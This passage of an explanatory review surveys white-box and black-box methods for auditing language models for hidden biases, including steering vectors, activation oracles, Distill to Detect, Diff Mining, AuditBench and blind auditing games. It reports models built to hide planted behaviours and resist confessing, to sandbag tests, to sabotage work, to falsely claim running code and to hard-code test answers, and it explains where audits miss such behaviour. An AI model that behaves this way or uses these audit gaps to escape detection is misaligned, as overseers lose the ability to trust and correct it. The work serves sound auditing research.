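Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, took that precaution by deriving their vectors from texts separate from the applications under test, such as descriptions full of gender stereotypes. They tested models with 7 or 8 billion weights on criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical exam questions.

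For each input, they first removed whatever gender or race signal the activations already contained along the vector's direction, then added a chosen amount:

$$h'=h-\rho\,\hat v+\lambda v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the direction, $\rho$ is how far the input already lies along that direction from a neutral point, and $v$ is the same direction scaled to the model. They set the scale from the range of signals the model produced on sample texts, excluding the extremes, so that $\lambda$ from −1 to 1 covers roughly what ordinary text produces. They ran every input at eleven values of $\lambda$ and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the sensitivity score. If the predicted chance of bad credit falls steadily from 40% at the masculine end to 30% at the feminine end, the slope is −5 percentage points per unit of $\lambda$.

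The black-box comparison in credit scoring added the applicant's gender to 1,000 otherwise unchanged profiles and measured the gap between the model's ratings of women and men. A later test used first names instead of stated gender. In the table, a negative number means that the model rated women as less likely than men to be bad credit risks.

| Model | Stated gender (black-box) | Steering score (white-box) | Strongly gendered names (black-box) |
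|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −5.11 | −4.26 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.36 | −2.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −1.17 | −0.91 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −3.66 | −1.84 |

(Cyberey and colleagues give the stated-gender figure for Qwen as −1.78 elsewhere in the paper.) The steering score measures a change of one unit, which is half the distance between the two ends, so it can't be compared directly with the gaps. For Llama, the stated gender made almost no difference, but steering suggested that gender mattered, and the test with names confirmed this without any steering. For Fin-Llama3, a model adapted to finance, the stated-gender result was even in the opposite direction from the results of the other two tests.

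The results with names are the best evidence in either study that steering can reveal a bias that affects real decisions. They also show that a black-box auditor could have found that bias by choosing a better cue. When Cyberey and colleagues included less strongly gendered names, the gap for Llama shrank to about half a point.

They also checked whether steering changed how the model used other information. For each feature of an application, such as credit history, they calculated how much of the variation in the predictions that feature alone explained. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. Steering apparently affected the model's use of gender and little else, which would be unlikely if it had simply disrupted the model.

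The trial results are harder to interpret. With Saul-7B, a legal model, steering towards the Black end raised convictions by 19.7 points per unit when the vector came from dialect texts, but by only 4.6 when it came from texts about racial identity. In the black-box test, Saul convicted Black defendants 2.9 points more often than White ones when dialect signalled race, but 14.7 points less often when the prompt stated race. Cyberey and colleagues favour steering here because its two results at least agree in direction. But the reversed black-box gap is also real behaviour, and it would affect defendants in a court that told the model their race.

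On university admissions and medical questions, both methods mostly found differences of less than one point, so steering does not automatically make a model look biased.

### Bias, risk or neither?

If Gemma's internal information about race never changes a decision on any real mortgage application, then on one view there is nothing to object to. A loan officer may know that a name is more common among Black Americans and still disregard it, and nobody would call that discrimination. Tripathy and Buckmann allow that such information may have legitimate uses, and that removing it might make a model worse at other tasks. On this view, steering only shows what the model would decide if the signal were forty times stronger than it is for any real applicant.

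The opposing view is that the model contains more than knowledge about names. If it had learned no connection between race and creditworthiness, strengthening the race signal should not turn approvals into denials. The model could have a bias that it doesn't normally act on, just as people can suppress a prejudice at work. This argument depends on evidence that the steered states resemble natural ones, and that evidence is thin for Gemma at strength 40. Tripathy and Buckmann also searched the activations with sparse autoencoders, which break them down into more interpretable components, but found no component that represented race. They suggest that the information may be spread over many components, or that their tool was too coarse to isolate it.

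A third view treats latent bias as a risk. If equal treatment depends on later layers suppressing a signal, it may fail when the model or its inputs change. A company could accidentally weaken that suppression by retraining the model for another purpose. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that people who control a model's instructions or training can make it discriminate. That doesn't show that latent bias is to blame, since any model can read the names in the application. They would have needed to compare Gemma with a model that lacked the internal difference, and find that model harder to manipulate.

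An auditor can reasonably call a latent difference a risk until a realistic input turns it into a different decision, and a bias after that. By that standard, Llama's credit scoring was biased, because ordinary first names were enough to change its predictions. Gemma's mortgage decisions present a risk of unknown size. The application form did not let applicants write in their own words, so the experiment did not show whether a cover letter in African American English would have changed the outcome. An auditor could test this with another set of matched pairs.

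## What can be learned from a model's internals or by comparing it with its base version?

Steering tests for a difference that the auditor already suspects, such as one between racial groups. The supermarket's auditor may not suspect anything yet. They can still search the shopping assistant's activations for signs of a preference if they have white-box access, or look for whatever the fine-tuning changed if they have a copy of the base version.

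### Probes and sparse autoencoders

From the activations $h$ at one layer, a linear probe computes a score

$$s = w\cdot h + b$$

and reports that a property is present if $s$ is above a threshold. The auditor finds the numbers $w$ and $b$ by fitting them to labelled examples. For the shopping assistant, these could be activations from texts that push a product and from texts that compare products fairly. The auditor would then run the probe over ordinary customer conversations. If the score jumped whenever a customer mentioned guests, that would be a lead, even if each answer looked reasonable.

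Researchers disagree about how much an auditor must suspect before using a probe. Talaei and colleagues list probes among the methods that can reveal hidden properties without predefined categories. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin write in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) that probes need a hypothesis about the behaviour. Both can be right because the hypothesis can be general. An auditor can build a probe for "pushing a product" without thinking of Marlo Cola or of guests, but that probe would probably miss a political bias.

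A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $a_i$ is how active that feature is. For any one word, nearly all the $a_i$ are zero. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. In the shopping assistant, an auditor might notice that a feature for fizzy drinks becomes active when a customer asks about party napkins. The auditor doesn't have to choose the topic, but does have to spot one odd feature among thousands. The dictionary may also lack a feature for the bias, which is one possible reason Tripathy and Buckmann found none for race in their mortgage model.

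### Asking another model about the activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made theirs by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to study. The auditor records activations from the target model, adds them at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, and asks a question in plain English, such as "What is this model trying to do?" The oracles learned from about a million examples, which consisted of questions about the system message the target had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded passage.

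An oracle trained on a base version also works on fine-tuned versions of it. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the invented biographies of 100 people, then recorded activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name. They asked the oracle for details that the sentence did not mention, such as the person's favourite food. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% before the oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. An auditor could record activations from a request about guests and ask the oracle which product the assistant is inclined to recommend. The auditor would not have to guess the brand, but would still have to choose a revealing text and a good question.

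The main weakness is that an oracle answers whether or not it has found anything. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes answers that are vague or made up. An oracle can also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case the auditor learns no more than they would from reading the text. Asking the same question repeatedly helps filter out wrong answers. On models that hide a secret word, an oracle's answers were right 47% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94% were right, but these covered only 19% of the cases.

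Oracles based on Qwen also tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions. In a test for flattery, one oracle was right only half the time, no better than guessing. Its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" were much more informative, with a flattering case getting a higher "Yes" score than an honest one 83% of the time. An auditor who asks whether the shopping assistant favours a brand should therefore compare the probability of "Yes" across conversations instead of accepting a "No".

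### How normal text can hide a change

All these tools examine a single model. Comparing that model with its base version narrows the search to what fine-tuning changed, which is small relative to what the two models share. The changes can be measurable even where both models write the same text.

Suppose that in a sentence about train times, the base version gives "Marlo" one chance in a million of being the next word, and the shopping assistant gives it ten in a million. Neither model will write it there in practice, but an auditor who can see the probabilities may find the same tenfold rise in thousands of other sentences. A model uses many of the same weights for every text, so training that makes "Marlo" more likely for customers with guests will usually make it a little more likely elsewhere too.

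Some of these changes do affect the text, through word choices that no reader would notice. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026), a model answered everyday moral questions under a system message that gave it a secret desire to harm the user but told it to behave helpfully. Amram removed every answer that looked suspicious. A base model, which had never been trained as a chat assistant, then computed how probable each remaining answer $x$ was after a description of a secretly harmful assistant ($A$) and after one of an ordinary assistant ($B$):

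$$\Lambda(x)=\log P(x\mid A)-\log P(x\mid B)$$

One answer is weak evidence, so Amram added up the scores of 30 answers. Using these totals to tell the two assistants apart, Amram got a result of 0.94, where guessing would give 0.5. GPT-4.1 got 0.48 when asked directly which assistant had written the answers. The method needs only black-box access to the suspect model, and it still reached 0.82 with a base model from another company.

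However, the auditor has to write down the candidate intentions first. The general description "has a hidden intention" also flagged a model that had merely been told to love owls. The intentions in the main tests came from a system message rather than training, although the signal was just as strong in new models trained on the secretly harmful assistant's answers.

### Distill to Detect

Talaei and colleagues designed Distill to Detect for an auditor who has no particular bias in mind to test for. The method turns small differences in word probabilities into a preference that shows in ordinary answers. The auditor needs the suspect model's word probabilities and a working copy of the base version.

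The auditor leaves the base version's weights unchanged and attaches a cartridge, a small block of adjustable numbers that the model processes as if they were a few extra words before every prompt. The numbers don't have to correspond to real words. In the most successful version, the block was 16 tokens long.

The auditor then trains the cartridge on 5,000 everyday instructions that have nothing to do with any suspected topic. The training makes

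$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_B(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

as small as possible. Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, $\pi_B$ gives the suspect's probabilities for the next word, and $\pi_\alpha$ gives those of the base version with cartridge $\alpha$ attached. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ compares the two sets of predictions, so the auditor is looking for the cartridge that makes the base version imitate the suspect most closely, on average.

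A large add-on could copy the suspect completely, including how it doesn't mention Fanta on unrelated topics, but a small one can copy only the change that accounts for most of the difference between the suspect and its base version. Talaei and colleagues expect this change to be the bias, because a bias raises the same few words repeatedly, while the other effects of fine-tuning are scattered. The auditor then questions the base version with the add-on attached, instead of questioning the suspect.

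Their theory also explains why the bias should be stronger in the cartridge than in the suspect. Suppose the bias adds 3 points to the score of "Fanta" in an answer about gardening, and the scattered changes subtract 2. The score would rise by only 1 point in the suspect, but by the full 3 in a cartridge that copied the bias and missed the scattered changes.

The measurements support only part of this theory. Talaei and colleagues split the owl model's changes into components and found that the eight largest contained 86% of the owl signal but only 51% of the total change, so the bias is concentrated. But if the scattered changes had been hiding the bias, leaving them out should have raised the signal above 100% of its original level, not reduced it to 86%.

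### What the cartridge revealed

Talaei and colleagues ran 30 Petri sessions on each model and counted the sessions in which the planted preference was named. For comparison, they used two other methods to train the base version to imitate the suspect. One was LoRA, a common add-on that adjusts a model's weights, and the other was retraining all the weights.

| Model that Petri questioned | Owls | Fanta |
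|---|---|---|
| The suspect itself | 37% | 33% |
| Base version with a cartridge | 70% | 100% |
| Base version with LoRA | 10% | 47% |
| Base version, fully retrained | 17% | 47% |

The investigator agent from AuditBench also did better with the cartridge, improving from 13% to 30% for owls and from 17% to 67% for Fanta. Among cartridges of 4 to 64 tokens, the 16-token one amplified the bias most. On a different base model, Qwen3-4B, the results were less reliable but the gains were still large, from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

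In another test, the owl model had further training in mathematics before the audit, as a real product might. With the cartridge, Petri found the preference in all 30 sessions before this training and in 28 of 30 after it. The first result doesn't match the 70% in the table, so the two tests may have used different versions of the owl model.

Limited capacity alone doesn't explain the cartridge's success. Talaei and colleagues tried LoRA add-ons of nine sizes on the Fanta model, the smallest with a sixteenth as many adjustable numbers as the one in the table. If limited capacity were enough, the small ones should have done much better, but none of the nine got above 47%, and the smallest reached 37%.

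The form of the add-on probably matters more. The biased models learned their preference by imitating a copy of the base version whose system message contained an instruction about owls or Fanta. A cartridge works like a system message, so it can come close to reproducing that instruction. Talaei and colleagues acknowledge this match and say that the amplification may be weaker for biases introduced in other ways. Someone planting a bias in a shopping assistant could use one of those other methods.

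Petri also reported a bias that nobody had planted. In about 25% of sessions, across both the owl and Fanta models, it concluded that the model favoured nuclear energy. In about 60% of those sessions, or roughly one in seven overall, this false finding was the only one it reported. This is why Talaei and colleagues don't count one positive session on its own as a detection.

Petri's instructions may have encouraged such reports by stating that someone had planted a preference in the model. Talaei and colleagues did not report running the same process on an honest fine-tuned model, so the process's false alarm rate is unknown. A preference that appears in 100% of sessions clearly stands out from one that appears in 25%, but the 40% for owls on Qwen3-4B is much less convincing. The auditor could check a suspicious result by running the same sessions on the base version.

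### Counting the words that fine-tuning raised

An auditor can also read the differences in word probabilities directly, without training anything. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both models on the same ordinary web text. At each position, they compare the raw score, or logit, that each model gives to every word $v$ in its vocabulary:

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{suspect}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

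The auditor lists the words whose scores rose most from the base version to the audited model, then counts how often each word appears on these lists. The suggested settings are 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each, and 100 words per list. The auditor needs scores for the whole vocabulary from both models, because an interface that gives only the few most likely words would leave out most of the useful ones.

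They tested this on a Llama model with 70 billion weights and 52 planted biases. The biases concerned what supposedly affects the scores that reward models give answers during training. One was that recipes score better with chocolate in them. The model had also been trained to hide its biases, but words related to about a third of the biases were still among the most frequent. "Chocolate" was on the list at 12.5% of positions, compared with the 0.1% expected if the lists drew evenly from a vocabulary of 100,000 words.

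Words in real lists are less evenly distributed than that, though. Common words such as "for" and "in" appeared at nearly 8% of positions, so "chocolate" did not stand out as much as the calculation suggests. Kocher and colleagues also already knew the 52 biases when they matched words to them. They matched "aluminum" and "iron" to a habit of quoting atomic numbers, which would be hard to guess from the words alone. Such a list is a good source of questions to ask the model, but it doesn't show what the model does.

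The results depend on the text used. Multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", which matched a bias about probabilities. An auditor of the shopping assistant should therefore include real customer conversations, some of which will mention guests.

### Differences in activations and weights

With white-box access to both models, the auditor can compare activations instead. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 33 fine-tuned models and their base versions on 10,000 random web texts. They subtracted the base version's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each of the first five tokens and averaged the results. They translated the average difference into words, and also added it to the model's activations to exaggerate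 whatever it represented. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the translated words included "Culinary", though the texts had nothing to do with cooking.

An agent with these results worked out the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models after giving five prompts to both the model and its base version. The best agent without them did so for 39% with 50 prompts. The agent with the results had more trouble getting the details right, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

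Minder and colleagues warn that these models were unusually easy to read. Each model's training examples all shared a theme, so the model learned to represent that theme constantly. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training examples considerably weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the level for naming the broad topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant words than Minder's at every mixture they tried, up to two unrelated texts per example, but they tested it only on versions of one small model trained on false baking facts.

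The shopping assistant's fine-tuning was also narrow, but its main theme was groceries. A method that finds the strongest theme would show that the assistant was trained to sell groceries, which the auditor already knows. Minder and colleagues' results show that auditors can often tell what a model was trained on, but a bias may be only a small part of that training.

Petrowitsch and colleagues subtracted the base version's weights from the suspect model's, found the few directions in which the difference shifts the activations most, and translated these into words. Their test models included one that worked a chosen topic into otherwise normal answers and one that gave negative answers about a particular person. The best version of the method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. The researchers already knew which word to look for, but an auditor would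 have to recognise it in the list.

In half of those tests, the hidden behaviour left little trace on ordinary text. Comparing weights still worked, but comparing word probabilities or activations mostly did not. For other models, the weight comparison failed and the other two worked, so an auditor with full access should use more than one method.

### Comparing only the answers

Some auditors can query both a model and its base version but see only the text of their answers, not their probabilities or activations. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested what such auditors can do in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They sent 1,000 real user prompts to a fine-tuned model and its base version. Another language model described how each pair of answers differed, and software grouped similar descriptions and turned each group into a claim, such as "this model gives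 more harmful advice". A judge model then checked the claims on 500 new prompts.

Simple text comparison did about as well as a more elaborate method that passed the same answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder. That method also used only the answers, so the result doesn't show that text comparison can match Distill to Detect, Diff Mining or Minder and colleagues' method. Nobody has yet tested it against those three.

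Both methods detected the harmful advice from a model trained on risky financial advice, though it appeared in answers to only 3.4% of the new prompts. With a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, both missed the assumption and instead detected that the model's answers were shorter and less detailed. Kempf and colleagues found that few of the prompts could have revealed the assumption, and that the model's answers never stated it.

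Activation oracles have done well on models of this kind. One of Karvonen and colleagues' oracles correctly identified the user's assumed gender 91% of the time. But the researchers had asked it about gender, while Kempf and colleagues' methods had to identify the topic without being given it. The text comparison could still reveal the cola bias if enough prompts involved guests, since the assistant names Marlo Cola in its answers.

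### Retraining the suspect to see what it learns quickly

An auditor may suspect a behaviour without knowing what activates it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the suspect on blatant examples of the behaviour while allowing only a small share of the trainable numbers to change. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should pick it up with less training. They measure this as

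$$R=\frac{e(p)}{e(1)}$$

where $e(p)$ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training with a share $p$ of the numbers, and $e(1)$ is the same after training with all of them. As in Distill to Detect, the restriction is essential. If every number can change, a model without the behaviour learns it just as well.

Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run computer code when it hasn't. Their ordinary test prompts did not reveal this behaviour. With 5% of the numbers trainable, $R$ was 0.64 for false claims about running code. It was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that other researchers had searched for extensively in the model and not found. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from their base version, using examples related but not identical to the hidden behaviours. However, Kane and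 colleagues had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly, and did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

For the shopping assistant, the auditor could train one copy to always recommend Marlo Cola and other copies to recommend rival colas. If the Marlo copy learned fastest, that would suggest an existing preference, even if the auditor didn't know about the guests. A popular brand might also be easier to learn, so the auditor should train copies of the base version the same way for comparison. A company could offer this test through a fine-tuning service without handing over the model's weights.

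### Confirming a lead

Most of these comparisons need the base version, which an outside auditor may not have, and they miss any bias that the two models share.

A difference that does appear may be harmless. For each of their models, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts but with normal answers. In one test, the phrase that activated the hidden behaviour ranked near the top of the word list for the model with that behaviour, which would have looked like a detection without the control. But the phrase ranked just as high for the control, because both models had learned to recognise it, even though the control had not learned to misbehave when it appeared.

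Comparing the shopping assistant with its base version might produce the words "basket", "delivery", "guests" and "Marlo". "Marlo" could appear because the assistant favours the brand, or because the brand came up often in the fine-tuning conversations. The auditor can find out by asking both models what to serve to guests. If the assistant recommends Marlo Cola far more often than the base version, fine-tuning has changed what it tells customers. If both recommend it equally often, the word list only reflects what the training conversations were about.

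## Do white-box tools beat black-box tools in controlled trials?

Researchers who invent a tool for reading a model's internals usually test it on models they chose, often knowing the models' hidden behaviours. A fair comparison changes only the tools and keeps the investigator and models the same. AuditBench, the collection of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, allows such a comparison.

### The AuditBench results

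Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator agent ordinary chat access in every run and, in most runs, one extra tool. They tested 13 set-ups, including chat alone, and ran each one 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 investigations per set-up. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
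|---|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Model-written user turns, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefills, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | White-box | 22.3% |

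The helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent could give it a hint about what to look for. The agent then received all the prompts and the target's responses. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat.

Honesty steering, which pushes a model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers, made the agent perform worse on every group of models. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into words, gave little benefit overall. The best white-box tools were activation oracles and a second kind of steering. Each of these two tools beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours in the group of models where white-box tools worked best.

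### Why the training made such a difference

Each behaviour appeared in four models. Two learned it from documents describing it and two from conversations displaying it. Within each pair, one model received milder training against confessing and the other stronger training, which penalised admissions directly.

With the milder training, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9% on the document-trained models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the conversation-trained models, both figures were around 34%. With the stronger training, the white-box tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points on the document-trained models and 3.8 points on the conversation-trained models.

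A likely reason is that a model trained on descriptions learns to state the behaviour as well as act on it, which gives a tool that turns activations into words more to find. In a blog post about the study, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before any training against confession, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and conversation-trained models on about 9%.

The best black-box tool, raw text completion with a helper, also worked better on document-trained models than on conversation-trained ones. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with milder training and 82.6% on those with stronger training. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on the conversation-trained models.

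The hardest group, which combined training on conversations with the stronger training against confession, had an average success rate of 22.2%. In this group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. These models had no written description to complete and rarely confessed, so the agent had to come across the behaviour itself. The shopping assistant, which learned its preference for Marlo Cola from conversations with customers, would probably belong in this group. Nobody knows which group best represents the hidden biases of real products.

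### Three hidden biases

One AuditBench behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On the document-trained model with milder training, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 with sparse autoencoders, in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with either prefills or raw text completion when it had a helper. The autoencoders returned features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the slant became clear.

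Those results may be somewhat flattering, because this was one of 12 models on which Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools.

No white-box tool helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, while user turns written with a helper exposed it in nearly every run. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle tools read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, which were unlikely to trigger the bias. The agent could not choose other texts for these tools, but it could steer the black-box helper with hints. Some of the black-box tools' lead may therefore come from how the researchers set up each tool.

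The behaviour closest to a secret loyalty is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The blog post lists it among the behaviours that ordinary chat often failed to reveal, and the paper's appendix charts the success rate for each tool. Even if an auditor asks about the right topic, a pro-Russian answer might look like one of several reasonable opinions, so the auditor would need to compare many answers.

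### When the agent has the evidence and still misses the behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by having another model judge whether the tools' outputs contained good evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent often didn't use the tools it had. It never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered this tool without a helper. When it could write prefills, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have used anyway.

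Other tools distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these runs, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model had a goal of self-preservation. The summaries made some behaviours easier to identify and others harder. The agent identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Honesty steering led models to report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

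The agent also had trouble interpreting good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder returned a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It made a similar mistake with black-box evidence when Petri's summaries described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during conversations, which the agent mistook for flattery. An agent auditing the shopping assistant could likewise notice a feature for parties but never ask the assistant which drinks to serve at a party.

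The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how tools are packaged may matter less as agents improve.

### What makes the scores look good

The agent was told that the model had a planted behaviour and that it should keep searching even after it had a likely answer. It was allowed ten guesses, so a run could count as successful even if nine of them were wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow fine-tuning may make their models easier to audit than models whose problems developed more diffusely.

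All 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. That rate matters a lot when biases are rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 shopping assistants secretly favour a brand, and an audit catches 58% of them but also flags 10% of the unbiased ones. It would flag 29 biased assistants and 95 unbiased ones, so about three-quarters of the assistants it flagged would be unbiased.

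### Blind games with innocent models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind game run by the UK's AISI. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on tests of ability, and another team had to work out which ones.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes on the activations. They then had another 80, during which they could also retrain the models. They classified a model correctly if they put the probability that it was deliberately underperforming at 90% or more when it was, or at 50% or less when it was not.

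| Model | Truth | Auditors' probability, first phase | After retraining was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Guilty | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Guilty | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase they classified only Oak correctly. They accused all three innocent models and said they were confident that only Cedar, which was guilty, should be deployed. The scoring rules probably encouraged them to exaggerate their probabilities, but that doesn't explain why they cleared Cedar.

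Most of these judgements relied on black-box evidence. The auditors looked for prompts that raised a model's scores by a surprising amount, but some innocent models improved more than Cedar did. Yew was in effect a copy of the trusted model the auditors had for comparison. The auditors expected Yew to be more capable than the trusted model, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

The white-box evidence was better, but the auditors didn't trust it. Deception probes gave Cedar raised scores on many of the tests, but they also reacted to harmless habits in other models, and the auditors couldn't be sure the probes detected deception at all. Taylor and colleagues think that relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions. AuditBench's agent could also fail to act on useful evidence it had.

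Retraining was the most useful method. The auditors trained a model on a single correct answer and checked whether its score on the whole test went up. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, which exposed it. But Baobab, which was innocent, also gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. The auditors ran out of time to retrain Oak on the hacking puzzles where it underperformed, and they became less suspicious of it. They classified two of the five models correctly. Later analysis showed that retraining would have raised Oak's score on the puzzles by about 35 points.

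In an easier practice game, the auditors caught one of two underperforming models, moderately suspected the other and accused none of the three normal models. The two games, with ten models and one team of auditors, are too small to establish a general false-alarm rate. They tested for underperformance, not bias. An auditor can train a model on the correct answer to a science question, but can't do the same for a question with no correct answer, such as what guests should drink.

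Black-box auditing did much better in a blind game at Anthropic, although the targets were easier. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two models without sabotage training. They ran Petri on all five with about 700 seed instructions. A human researcher then had two hours to study the results and classified every model correctly.

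Petri's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had correctly flagged sabotage in individual conversations with the other two, but averaging over thousands of transcripts hid those flags. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An auditor of the shopping assistant should do the same, since a few strange answers about parties would hardly change an average.

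*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an earlier auditing game in which three of four teams uncovered a model's hidden objective. The methods used on that model included sparse autoencoders, analysis of its training data and direct questioning, so the overall result doesn't show how much the white-box tools helped.

### Newer tools and a trial with medical biases

A newer white-box tool makes a model describe its own hidden behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on using about 600 models with known behaviours, all built from the same base model. They then attached it to the AuditBench models. The standard investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with this tool, compared with 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool.

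Those comparison figures don't match the current AuditBench results. Sheshadri and colleagues found a fault in the data used for the stronger training against confession, retrained the affected models and reran their experiments. The best black-box tool now reaches 58.0%, so the adapter may no longer have a meaningful lead.

The adapter also produces many false reports. It tends to make a model claim one of the behaviours the adapter was trained on, even when the model has none of them. With a version of the adapter attached, the two underperforming models from the UK game reported some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers. AuditBench models that don't underperform reported it in 15.8%. An auditor could learn something from that difference, but not from a single report.

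None of AuditBench's twelve tools compares a model with its base version. That comparison improved the same investigator's results on the owl and Fanta models that Talaei and colleagues made.

The trial closest to an audit for bias used medical questions. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave each model one of three biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An agent running on Gemma-4-31B audited 163 models, three times each. The agent began with ten examples that showed the bias, a much better start than most auditors would have. It could then question the model and, in some runs, use a white-box tool.

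The white-box tools were honesty steering, sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from many layers into words. All three helped with the racial bias. On the age bias, steering lowered the agent's score by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. Black-box success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model's written reasoning openly used the bias. Wang and colleagues had trained the models only on which answer to choose, not on how to explain it, so the reasoning could still reveal the bias. A model that had learned to give misleading reasons would be harder to audit this way.

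### What extra access can add

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much such explanations matter. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it, by following a hidden rule. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to explain them falsely, and a third received no training in explaining them. An investigator running on GPT-5.1, a stronger model than the one AuditBench used, worked out a rule from ten decisions, with or without the output of one tool. A second model then used that rule to predict further decisions.

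When the models explained themselves truthfully, black-box questioning matched or beat every white-box tool. When the explanations were false or missing, gradient-based tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points. A gradient measures how much the model's decision would shift if part of its input changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing (which maps how parts of a model influence each other) gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradients tracked which facts determined the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts were in the input.

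They also proved a limit on what a white-box tool can add. Suppose an auditor has some of the model's answers and its explanation, and uses them as well as anyone could to predict its decision on a new case. Let $G$ be the accuracy the auditor could gain by also seeing the tool's output. Then

$$0 \le G \le \sqrt{I/2}$$

Here $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision to someone who already knows everything else. If questioning has already revealed all there is to know, $I$ is zero and the tool can't help. To add 5 points of accuracy, a tool needs an $I$ of at least 0.005 nats.

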